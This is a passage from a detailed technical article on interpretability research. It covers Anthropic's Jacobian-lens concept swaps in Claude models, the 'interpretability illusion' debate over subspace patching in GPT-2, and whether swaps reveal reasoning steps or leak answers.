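Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain which directions the averaging keeps. If a step along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens leaves that direction out. It keeps a direction that raises the score by 1 in every context. The lens favors directions whose effects are large, steady across later token positions, and similar across contexts, which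 suits the search for concepts that many different computations can use. But Ostrow and colleagues also note that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any individual Jacobian in it. The lens therefore provides only a candidate for the direction that matters on a particular prompt, and the swap is needed to test it.

The lens also works poorly in early layers. In Claude, its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, attribute this to the lens's linear approximation. A Jacobian accurately predicts only the effects of small changes, and a single linear map becomes less accurate as more layers separate an activation from the output. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they found that the error was smaller in layers closer to the output.

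Yan and colleagues also show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be the best linear predictor of the model's later final-layer states. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian, since a few of their entries are enormous. Even a good predictor of the output can be a poor guide to the steps before it. The Anthropic team compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, an older method that researchers fit to the model's own predictions. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate was "Mars", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens put "red" first from layer 38 onwards, on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 100 at the top, so it would have been of little use for replacing Mars with another planet.

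### The swap in numbers

To exchange a source concept s for a target concept t, the team puts their two J-lens directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. It then computes

c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. V⁺h gives two coordinates, the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. The function σ swaps these coordinates.

Suppose activations have only three entries, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the activation be h = (3.3, 0.4, 2). Three units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant" add up to (3.3, 0.4, 0), so the coordinates are (3, 0.5) and the remainder is (0, 0, 2). The swap changes the coordinates to (0.5, 3). Adding half a unit of "spider", three units of "ant" and the same remainder gives h′ = (2.3, 2.4, 2). The third entry stays at 2 because both directions are zero there.

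The pseudoinverse is necessary because the "spider" and "ant" directions overlap, as we might expect for two small animals. The dot product of h with the "ant" direction is 2.3, but most of that comes from "spider". Using the pseudoinverse to separate the two gives a coefficient of only 0.5 for "ant".

The formula also simplifies. If c_s and c_t are the two coordinates, the change is

h′ − h = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

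In the example this is 2.5 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0), or (−1, 2, 0). The swap moves the activation along a single line, from "spider" towards "ant", and the distance depends on how much more "spider" than "ant" the activation contained. If the two amounts are equal, the swap changes nothing. The basic swap has no strength to tune, though the researchers could scale it and sometimes doubled it. In the Texas experiment, they set the strength themselves.

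The team swaps the concept at every token position and over a range of layers, which also replaces any other copies of it there. The swap therefore tests whether the concept matters somewhere in that range, whereas an interchange intervention at one location also tests where it matters.

### Plans, translations and decisions

In the spider example, the unspoken step identifies an animal. The team also swapped intermediates of other kinds.

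One example was a planned rhyme. The model received the line "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it, the J-lens listed "fight". When the team swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters because an edit that only made the model more likely to say "light" would not explain why an earlier word changed to suit it.

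Lindsey and colleagues had found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku with their transcoder features. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the line that ended in "rabbit". Suppressing them and activating features for "green" changed the ending only when the edit was made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage made the line end in the inserted word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which may mean the model does not always plan or the transcoder misses some plans.

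Another swap used a Chinese prompt that asked for the opposite of 小 ("small"), which the model answered with 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the J-lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions computed for those English words with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长, the Chinese word for "long". In Haiku, the 2025 study had replaced features for the size of "small" with features for the heat of "hot", taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the prompt used. Both experiments suggest that the model finds the opposite in a form that several languages share, then expresses it in the required language.

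The intermediate can also be a decision. The team showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A. They told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, and asked for a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens listed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both prompts mentioned both strategies, so the lists reflected a selection and not just the wording. Swapping the model's internal representation of one strategy for the other changed its answer from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one. An edit that only favored one letter could not have produced both changes.

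The team also tested whether different questions use the same representation by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic reports that the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit should have changed at most one answer. But countries were a favorable case. Across 192 such trials that also included months, animals and numbers, well under half of the swaps at ordinary strength gave the predicted answer.

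### Arithmetic, one step after another

The examples so far have a single unspoken step, but arithmetic can require several, in an order that we know in advance. The team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. Solving this step by step requires computing 21, then 42, then 49.

The numbers appeared in the J-lens output in that order. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the list at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

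To check that the numbers affected the answer at these same layers, the team used a method that does not involve the J-lens. It averaged the residual stream over many problems in which the first intermediate was 21, and over many in which it had some other value. It then added the difference between the two averages to the original run, one layer at a time. Changing the first intermediate redirected the answer at around layer 71, but not much earlier or later. Changing the second worked at around layer 79, and changing the final value worked only in the last few layers. Because the two methods agree, the order is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens.

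The team also made J-lens swaps on the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Concept in the original run | Replacement | Answer this implies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 4 or 17 | Another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |
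| 7 | Another number | Depends on the number | The implied answer became more likely but did not come first |

The two swaps that insert 63 produced different answers, depending on which intermediate was replaced. The model doubled 63 and added 7 when 63 replaced 21, but only added 7 when 63 replaced 42. If the direction for 63 simply pushed the model towards a particular output, the answers should have been the same.

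The swaps expose only some of the steps, even on a problem where they mostly succeed. The model must use both 4 and 17 to get 21, but swapping their J-lens directions had almost no effect. The team infers that the first addition happens outside the representations that the lens captures.

### Fifty two-hop prompts

Individual examples show that such swaps can work, but not how often. To test this systematically, the team used 50 two-hop factual prompts with known intermediates. They replaced each intermediate with a random one from the same category, such as an animal with another animal. Choosing at random kept them from selecting the pairs that worked best. Staying within the category ensured that the second question still made sense, since a question about the number of legs applies to an ant but not to a country.

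A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement concept became the model's most likely next token. By this standard, swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These rates are high for such a strict criterion, although the chance of meeting it by luck depends on the question. A model is much less likely to name a particular country's capital by accident than a particular number of legs.

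The sample is small, however. If each prompt contributed one trial, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81% for the 70% figure and about 40% to 67% for the 54% figure, so the results are weak evidence that the larger models differ from Haiku. The prompts also suited the method, because each intermediate had a single-token name and the basic J-lens has no direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens.

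The team repeated the swaps with directions from the tuned lens and from the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to intermediate layers without any correction. In all three models, J-lens directions changed the answer as predicted substantially more often than these directions did. The swap therefore depends on more than having some direction associated with the right word.

The team also tested whether two-hop answers depend on what the J-lens captures. At each token position, it deleted the ten most active J-lens directions, except any that belonged to the model's ten most likely next tokens. Without the deletion, Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the two-hop prompts correctly. Deleting the directions across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to almost zero but hardly changed performance on tasks such as sentiment classification. The model therefore needs something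 in these directions for two-hop questions in particular, and the swaps indicate that this includes the intermediate concept.

### Why an outside reviewer was persuaded

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who works on Google's Gemini models, to review the study publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the study's central scientific claim, that the model has some kind of "cognitive space" where it stores intermediate results as it processes a prompt. For each experiment, he asks whether a simpler hypothesis could explain the result.

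Nanda already expected something like this. Language models can solve problems with two or three steps before producing a word, so they must store intermediate results, and it would be efficient to represent each concept in a consistent way. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them the text will require. Many later computations may need "basketball", so it helps if the concept is always represented by the same direction. Some of those computations simply output the word, which may be why a lens built from the model's effects on its own output finds directions that the model also uses for reasoning.

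Nanda considered another explanation for why the two-hop swaps work. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might never identify France. It could derive a general "Frenchness" from the word "champagne", separately work out that it needs a capital city, and add the two together to get Paris. Swapping "France" for another country would then work because it changed the Frenchness, even though the model had not taken two steps in sequence. Nanda thinks this is unlikely, mainly because the team found that swapping the intermediate concept takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

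He found several of the other examples harder to explain away. In the couplet, the model had to represent the final word and work out which word should come before it. In the choice between A and B, he saw no reason for the end of the prompt to represent "repeat" or "switch" unless the model was using that as a step towards the letter. In the arithmetic problem, the intermediate results appeared in the right order, and a method independent of the J-lens identified the same layers.

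Nanda gives the Chinese example less weight because the English and Chinese words for "big" may have similar directions, and the English word might rank higher only because its vector is longer. He also expects J-lens directions to be noisy approximations of whatever the model uses. He thinks this noise does more harm in a swap than in a reading, because the swap adds the error to the activation along with the concept. He is unconvinced by some of the study's finer claims about how this space is organized, and his attempt to repeat the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. But he thinks the evidence that the space exists is strong enough to persuade a sceptic, although he already expected to find it himself.

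## The case that a successful swap shows control and not mechanism

Sceptics reject an assumption in Anthropic's argument, that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer only if the model was already using "spider" to reach it. They argue the new answer shows that the altered activations are enough to produce 6, but not that the unaltered model got 8 from the part the researchers changed.

Suppose the model had memorized "8" for the whole phrase about webs. It might still have layers that retrieve an animal's number of legs, because other prompts require them. On the web prompt, these layers contribute nothing because no animal is represented in the place they read from. If a researcher writes "ant" there, the layers retrieve 6, and if their output outweighs the memorized 8, the model answers 6. The swap would then succeed through layers that played no part in the model's original answer.

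The inference from a successful swap to a mechanism goes as follows:

1. The researcher changes part of an activation from its "spider" value to its "ant" value, and the answer changes from 8 to 6.
2. With the rest of the run left alone, the altered activation is therefore sufficient to produce 6.
3. The altered activation produces 6 by the same route by which the original activation produced 8. (This is the premise in dispute.)
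4. The unaltered model therefore gets its answer from the part that the researcher changed.

The swap provides no evidence for the disputed premise, because the researcher sees only the answer and not how the model reached it. Grant and colleagues identify a closely related assumption, that interventions create states realistic for the model. They call it fundamental to using causal interventions and say researchers often leave it untested.

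### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a case in which the disputed premise is false. (Nanda later reviewed Anthropic's study and found it persuasive.) They started from two conditions that a patch along a single direction must meet to change the answer. The base and source activations must differ along that direction, or the patch transfers nothing, and later layers must respond to changes along it.

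A direction that the model really uses varies with the concept and affects later layers. But a direction can also get these two properties from two unrelated components: a "causally disconnected" one that varies with the concept but does not affect later layers, and a "dormant" one that would affect later layers but hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

Take an activation with two entries. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the concept, and later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but any other value would affect the answer. Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0), and patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two entries equally. The source minus the base is (2, 0), and its component along v is √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × v, or (1, 1), to the base:

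(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The dormant entry is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs. Patching in the opposite direction, from (−1, 0) into (1, 0), gives (0, −1), so the sign of the dormant entry depends on the value of the concept. No other obvious patch has this effect.

| Patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) | Result | Entry that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First entry only | (1, 0) | Stays at 0 |
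| Second entry only | (−1, 0) | Stays at 0 |
| Both entries, as a whole | (1, 0) | Stays at 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Changes from 0 to 1 |

An equal mixture moves the dormant entry furthest, so methods such as DAS, which search for directions whose patches work, favor that mixture.

A slightly larger network has a real route alongside the false one. It turns an input x into the hidden entries (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which is x. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The real route still carries the old value, 1, and the dormant second entry supplies the missing 4. Anyone who looked only at outputs would think both patches had found where the network stores x.

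### Who received the milk

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a trained model, GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model supplies "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. Wang and colleagues found that the multi-layer perceptron in layer 8, which lies between the two groups, made no significant contribution.

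Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for the position of the names, once inside this perceptron and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The perceptron has 3,072 hidden entries, which a matrix reduces to 768 numbers before adding them to the stream. At least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions therefore cannot affect anything later, and one can split any direction exactly into a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that it passes on. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they used the part that does not affect the three main name-copying heads.

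The score for each patch is the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that the patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What the patch replaces | Perceptron: lead removed | Perceptron: IIA | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
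| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The perceptron results follow the pattern of the two-entry example. Replacing the whole activation slightly helped the correct name, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of that name's lead. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output was removed. This part and the rest of the direction were about equal in length, as the theory predicts for the most effective mixture. The patch also made the perceptron's output depend strongly on the order of the names, which had barely affected it before.

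Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. The most informative control replaced the perceptron's weights with random ones. DAS found a direction there too, and adding the resulting change to the real perceptron's output reduced the lead even more. A random perceptron has learned nothing about names, so the direction must exist because of the perceptron's position between two components that exchange the information.

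In the residual stream, removing the ignored part made little difference. The direction was also close to one that the researchers had computed separately from what most affects the attention of the name-copying heads, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The same search therefore found one direction that the model uses and one that it doesn't.

### Facts that a layer need not store

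The other experiment, on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), is closer to the spider example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports patches between 40 pairs of such facts, with a separate DAS direction for each pair. Patching one direction in a perceptron could make the model give the other landmark's city. The effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole perceptron activation did almost nothing.

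This result helps explain a puzzle about editing facts. Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small adjustment to one perceptron's output matrix. Hase and colleagues found that such edits also work in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction can be turned into an edit of this kind that has the same effect at the patched token. Conversely, in layers 20 to 35 they could closely imitate ROME's edits with a related change along one direction, and the imitation failed when they removed the direction's ignored part. An edit is allowed to create a new route, since its purpose is to change the model, so its success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

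Makelov and colleagues give what they call an informal argument for expecting such directions in any perceptron that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The perceptron's input matrix and non-linearity preserve most of the information in the stream, so some direction in its hidden activations will track the concept. Some direction there can also imitate the message between the two components, because the output matrix can write in any direction of the stream.

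They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, where no earlier component can bypass the patch to reach later layers at the same token position. Anthropic's J-lens swaps edit the residual stream and have a further protection. A J-lens direction is an average of gradients, and a gradient has no component along a direction that leaves the output unchanged. To the accuracy of that linear approximation, a J-lens direction therefore cannot contain anything that later layers never use. It could still contain something that they use elsewhere but not on the spider prompt. This protection also doesn't rule out the memorized-phrase case, in which "ant" itself triggers a retrieval that the model was not relying on.

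### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". They first object to the definition, which classifies a direction as illusory if its patch loses most of its effect without the part that the output ignores. In the network with hidden entries (x, 0, x), everyone agrees that the third entry is a good place to find x. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which contributes 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0 to the output. Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This removes four fifths of the effect, so the definition classifies the direction as illusory, even though Makelov and colleagues consider it sound.

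This calculation is weaker than it looks because it uses the remainder at its reduced length, while patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. With the remainder rescaled to that length, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so nothing is lost. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would increase the loss, but the patching formula gives the opposite result. The same footnote says the original experiments did rescale, so a shortened vector cannot explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%. However, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would also pass the rescaled test. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it leaves a remainder along the same line, and the test cannot tell good directions from bad ones in this network, with or without rescaling.

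The broader objection does not depend on that number. Ordinary inputs make a layer's activations vary in some directions, and the next layer ignores some directions. Training does not force the two sets of directions to be perpendicular, so even a faithful representation will usually have a part that the next layer ignores. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that the perceptron cases will be common, but regard them as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

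Wu and colleagues also argue that the suspicious direction can be a real part of the mechanism. In the same network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the third entry contributes x. The network can be described as computing x − x + x, where two copies of the input reach the output and a third term cancels one of them. On this description, the patch used an existing route by changing one copy and leaving the cancelling term alone. They would consider a well-supported case in a language model interesting evidence of hidden causal structure, which they think an interpretability method should find.

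Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading and acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation that would settle the matter. They think models are unlikely to contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly, and the directions in random perceptrons make this even less likely. They also assume that attention heads and perceptrons are meaningful units, since other studies find that they do different kinds of work. Someone who freely mixes coordinates across these units has much less reason to call the direction illusory.

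### Disagreement over the experiments

Wu and colleagues consider the evidence from real models weak. The direction in the perceptron had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. By comparison, GPT-2 gets about 91.6% of the sentences right, and their own study of Alpaca found IIAs of around 85% even on unfamiliar prompts. They also distrust measuring a patch by how much of the right name's lead it removes. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead without changing the model's behaviour.

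That example is far from the actual case. GPT-2's average lead in these sentences is about 3.3 in log-odds, or 27 to 1 in favor of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that lead reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so we shouldn't expect any single component to reverse the answer. A researcher looking for contributors would notice this perceptron, but one who required a high IIA would not. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust small effects more than large ones.

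Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about factual recall. A direction trained and tested on the same pair of facts only has to make the model return the source's answer. A trivial algorithm that always returns that answer would behave the same way, and many directions could probably produce this behavior. They say they would not endorse such a design. The experiment still shows that changing a fact by intervening on a layer is poor evidence that the layer stores it, but it provides little evidence about a direction that works across many unseen facts.

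When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, they largely agreed with Makelov and colleagues about where the information is. The best direction reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after the layer in question, and about 4% in the perceptron. They traced most of the increase to that layer's attention heads, as Wang and colleagues' analysis would suggest. With a demanding threshold and separate test data, DAS had located the information correctly.

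Geiger co-authored both the reply and the published version of the original paper. The published version keeps the word "illusion", but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The two sides did not settle whether a contribution that cancels out on every ordinary input belongs to the mechanism. The answer depends partly on whether a network can have several correct explanations. They also did not establish how often successful swaps in trained models depend on dormant routes. Both sides could check their GPT-2 results against an earlier analysis of the mechanism, but no such analysis exists for most swaps in large models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in language models so they would know which route each intervention had taken.

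## Does the swap change the intermediate step or smuggle in the answer?

In the memorized-phrase case, the swap at least made later layers retrieve a fact about ants. But a swap might also succeed without later layers retrieving how many legs an ant has. If the direction for "ant" already points partly towards "6", replacing "spider" with "ant" adds some of the "6" direction to the activation.

The swap formula shows how large such a leak could be. A J-lens swap changes the activation by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), where c_s and c_t are the amounts of the old and new concepts. Let u be a direction of length 1 that stands for the new answer. The swap moves the activation along u by

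(c_s − c_t)(v_t · u − v_s · u).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation contains 4 more units of "France" than of "China", and that "Beijing" has a dot product of 0.3 with "China" and 0.05 with "France". Swapping the countries then adds 4 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 1 unit of "Beijing". If "Paris" has a dot product of 0.3 with "France" and 0.05 with "China", the swap also removes 1 unit of "Paris". Anthropic's team makes this edit at every token position and in many layers, so small overlaps might add up to enough to change the answer. Some overlap is likely, because anything that makes a model more likely to mention France probably also makes it more likely to mention Paris.

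### Two clues added in parallel

An overlap between "France" and "Paris" could also be part of how the model normally gets its answer, as in Nanda's hypothesis about champagne and "Frenchness". *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* states the hypothesis in terms of output vectors, where the vector that scores "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a direction that means "is a capital city". If the model reaches "Paris" by adding the two, it never applies g to the result of f, as g(f(x)) would require.

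Adding clues in parallel differs from a leak, where the swap is misleading because the new answer comes from a coincidence in the geometry of the model's representations. A model that adds clues in parallel does use "French" to get to Paris, and the swap correctly shows this. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model first identified the country and then looked up its capital.

This kind of addition works better for capitals than for leg counts. If "8" were close to both "spider" plus "number of legs" and "octopus" plus "number of legs", then "spider" and "octopus" would have to be close to each other. This problem doesn't arise for capitals because each country has its own. The spider prompt is therefore a better test of two-step reasoning than a prompt about capitals, although it has fewer plausible answers.

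An older proposal also replaces the single intermediate, but with a spread of candidates. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, asked for the first letter of the color of a common banana. In the middle layers, Llama-2-13B gave high scores to several colors, such as yellow, brown and green. Near the output it gave high scores to the matching letters, in a similar order. They suggested that the model applies the second step to all the candidates at once, and modelled this as

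a₂ = Q a₁,

where a₁ lists the scores of the possible intermediates in a middle layer, a₂ lists the scores of the possible answers in the final layer, and Q is a matrix that depends on the question but not on its subject.

They fitted Q by linear regression on 6,547 prompts about celebrities' birthplaces, with 117 countries as the possible intermediates. From about two thirds of the way up the network, the countries' scores explained more than half of the variance in the answers' scores. On average, the countries' scores predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores in the middle layers did. A matrix fitted on real celebrities also explained over 30% of the variance for people with invented names, about whom the model could not have memorized anything.

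Shalev and colleagues argue that the matching order is hard to explain if colors and letters are independent associations with "banana". That is a fair point against simple memorization, but they acknowledge that they did not test causation. "Frenchness" could raise the scores of both France and Paris, and "Italianness" those of Italy and Rome, which would produce the same linear relation without a second step. If they are right that the model spreads its intermediate inference over several candidates, swapping one pair of concepts also leaves the other candidates in place.

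### Comparing the depths at which swaps work

The Anthropic team tested whether swapping the intermediate smuggles in the answer by comparing it with swapping the answers directly. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they exchanged either the intermediates, such as France and China, or the answers, such as Paris and Beijing, over different ranges of layers. If the country swap worked only because the representation of "China" contains some of "Beijing", the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth.

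This is the best evidence against a leak in those experiments. It also counts against parallel addition, because if the model represented France and Paris as two expressions of Frenchness, either swap should have about the same effect in the same layers. However, the comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, and with a median of 17 percent, some prompts may have no gap.

Another problem is that the control assumes a J-lens swap of the answer would work as soon as the model has an answer to replace. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found in *MicroLens* that J-lens directions are poor at setting an output in the middle layers. They used Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers, and pushed the activation at the last token towards the name of another country's capital. With the logit lens's direction for that capital, the push succeeded on at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 onwards.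 With the J-lens direction, it reached that rate only from layer 28. The two directions for the same word were almost perpendicular at layer 8 (cosine 0.06) and still far apart at layer 20 (cosine 0.31).

An answer swap might therefore fail in the middle layers because the J-lens direction is poor at writing answers there, even if the model already has the answer. Zahedi and colleagues made much larger edits than a typical swap, at a single position and in a much smaller model, so their result does not invalidate the control. But the control would be more convincing if it also used logit-lens directions for the answers.

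The choice of lens also affects how early an intermediate seems to arise. *R-Lens* describes a version of the J-lens whose modified backward pass reduces the build-up of errors. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this version listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first listed it at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, deleting the new lens's directions for the intermediates reduced accuracy on 30 two-hop questions more than deleting the J-lens directions did. If intermediates arise that early, the true gap between intermediate and answer could be wider than 17 percent, unless better directions would also show the answers arising earlier.

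The Anthropic team also repeated the swaps with a representation of the intermediate that they built without the J-lens. For each intermediate, they averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Varying the questions dilutes any one answer in the average. They split each resulting vector into a part made of up to 25 J-lens directions, which explained roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-lens part gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials, about the same as an ordinary J-lens swap. Swapping the remainder gave it in 28%, and in only 6% when the team held the J-lens part at its original value.

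So the swaps do not depend on the J-lens vector for one word. But the 25 directions could include words that are common answers, such as a country's capital or language. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) has the same problem with models that answer questions about images. Its swaps generally had stronger effects when they represented a concept by a larger set of words instead of its name alone. Stronger effects are useful for controlling a model, but the more related words a researcher includes, the harder it is to rule out that the answer is among them.

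### One swap, sixteen questions

The Anthropic team applied the same France-to-China swap to prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, because a single leaked answer could not answer all four questions. The full experiment covered four categories of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions for each. Each category had four concepts, and therefore twelve ordered pairs to swap, which made 16 × 12 = 192 trials. The predicted answer came first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the team doubled the strength of the swap.

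If the "China" direction contained only "Beijing", the swap would not have changed the model's answer about the continent to Asia. But the direction could contain a little of everything associated with China, so the swap could insert many facts at once, like those a model retrieves on reading "Michael Jordan". That would be more than leaking the answer, because the model would still have to select the fact that fits the question, but it might not need a fresh lookup.

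These prompts also name the country, so the model does not have to infer it. They show that the model uses the same representation of "France" to answer several questions. The experiment with Spanish passages is closer to the spider prompt in this respect, since the passages never named their language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and its answer for the pre-euro currency from the peseta to the franc.

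To explain why so many of the 192 swaps failed, the team measured what they call workspace loading, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the J-lens direction of the original concept in a run without a swap. They averaged it over the concept's position in the prompt and the position where the model answers. Swaps were more effective when loading was higher. Countries had the highest loading and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly.

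The team offers two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers using representations that the lens doesn't capture, or it may represent the numbers within what the lens captures, but in directions that don't match the lens's directions for the number words.

Loading is limited evidence about leakage, because a low loading would predict failure whether successful swaps work through an intermediate step or a leaked answer. The size of a swap depends on c_s − c_t, so a swap barely changes an activation that contains little of the original concept. The gain from doubling the strength suggests that some of the failed swaps were too small.

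Overlap between the concepts in a category may also matter. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the 192 trials (48 per category) on Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times.

| Category | Average cosine between its concepts | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.36 | 33 of 48 |
| Animals | 0.39 | 24 of 48 |
| Months | 0.67 | 16 of 48 |
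| Number words | 0.64 | 0 of 48 |

Swapping two directions that nearly coincide changes little. This fits both months and number words, but it cannot explain why the two categories differ.

### Qwen, where swapping the answer worked better

The Anthropic results come from models whose weights are not public. Nanda and two researchers from the MATS training programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed a J-lens from 25 passages of 128 tokens. In each test they measured how much a swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. They compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer, the Chinese word for the intermediate, and logit-lens directions.

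The multilingual swaps replicated. On two-hop facts, swapping the intermediate at first seemed to have a weak but real effect, but the researchers then found that swapping the answer "strictly dominated" it. This is roughly what we would expect from a leak or parallel addition, and the opposite of the timing control's result in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed altogether.

They think the two-hop questions were too easy. Qwen could answer only fairly simple ones, involving pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are linearly related. The two swaps were about equally effective on some individual prompts. They attribute the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes of their own or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

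This explanation is plausible but came after the result. It predicts that intermediate swaps should win in the earlier layers once the questions pair concepts with unrelated answers. If it is right, many two-hop facts about countries are poor evidence for a second step in any model, including Claude. The failure on arithmetic matters more than the failure on poetry, because some of the best evidence against leakage came from Claude's arithmetic, where inserting the same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate it replaced.

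As a baseline for their study of looped models, Wang and Reid used the same Qwen model with a lens computed from 1,000 passages. The swap succeeded in 80 of the 192 trials, close to the 76 in Claude. On two-hop prompts, 47 of 90 swaps gave the predicted answer, although the unmodified model answered only 57 of the 90 correctly.

These figures are compatible with Nanda, Blank and Bhatia's result. A success rate shows that the intermediate swap redirects the answer, but not whether swapping the answer would have redirected it more effectively. Another of Wang and Reid's experiments suggests that Qwen's middle layers already contain much of the answer. They deleted single directions in layers 24 to 48 of 64, using 36 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Deleting the concept that the question was about left 26 answers correct, deleting the answer's direction left 19, and deleting an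 unrelated word left all 36. But these layers extend well past the middle of the network, so some may come after the model has worked out the answer.

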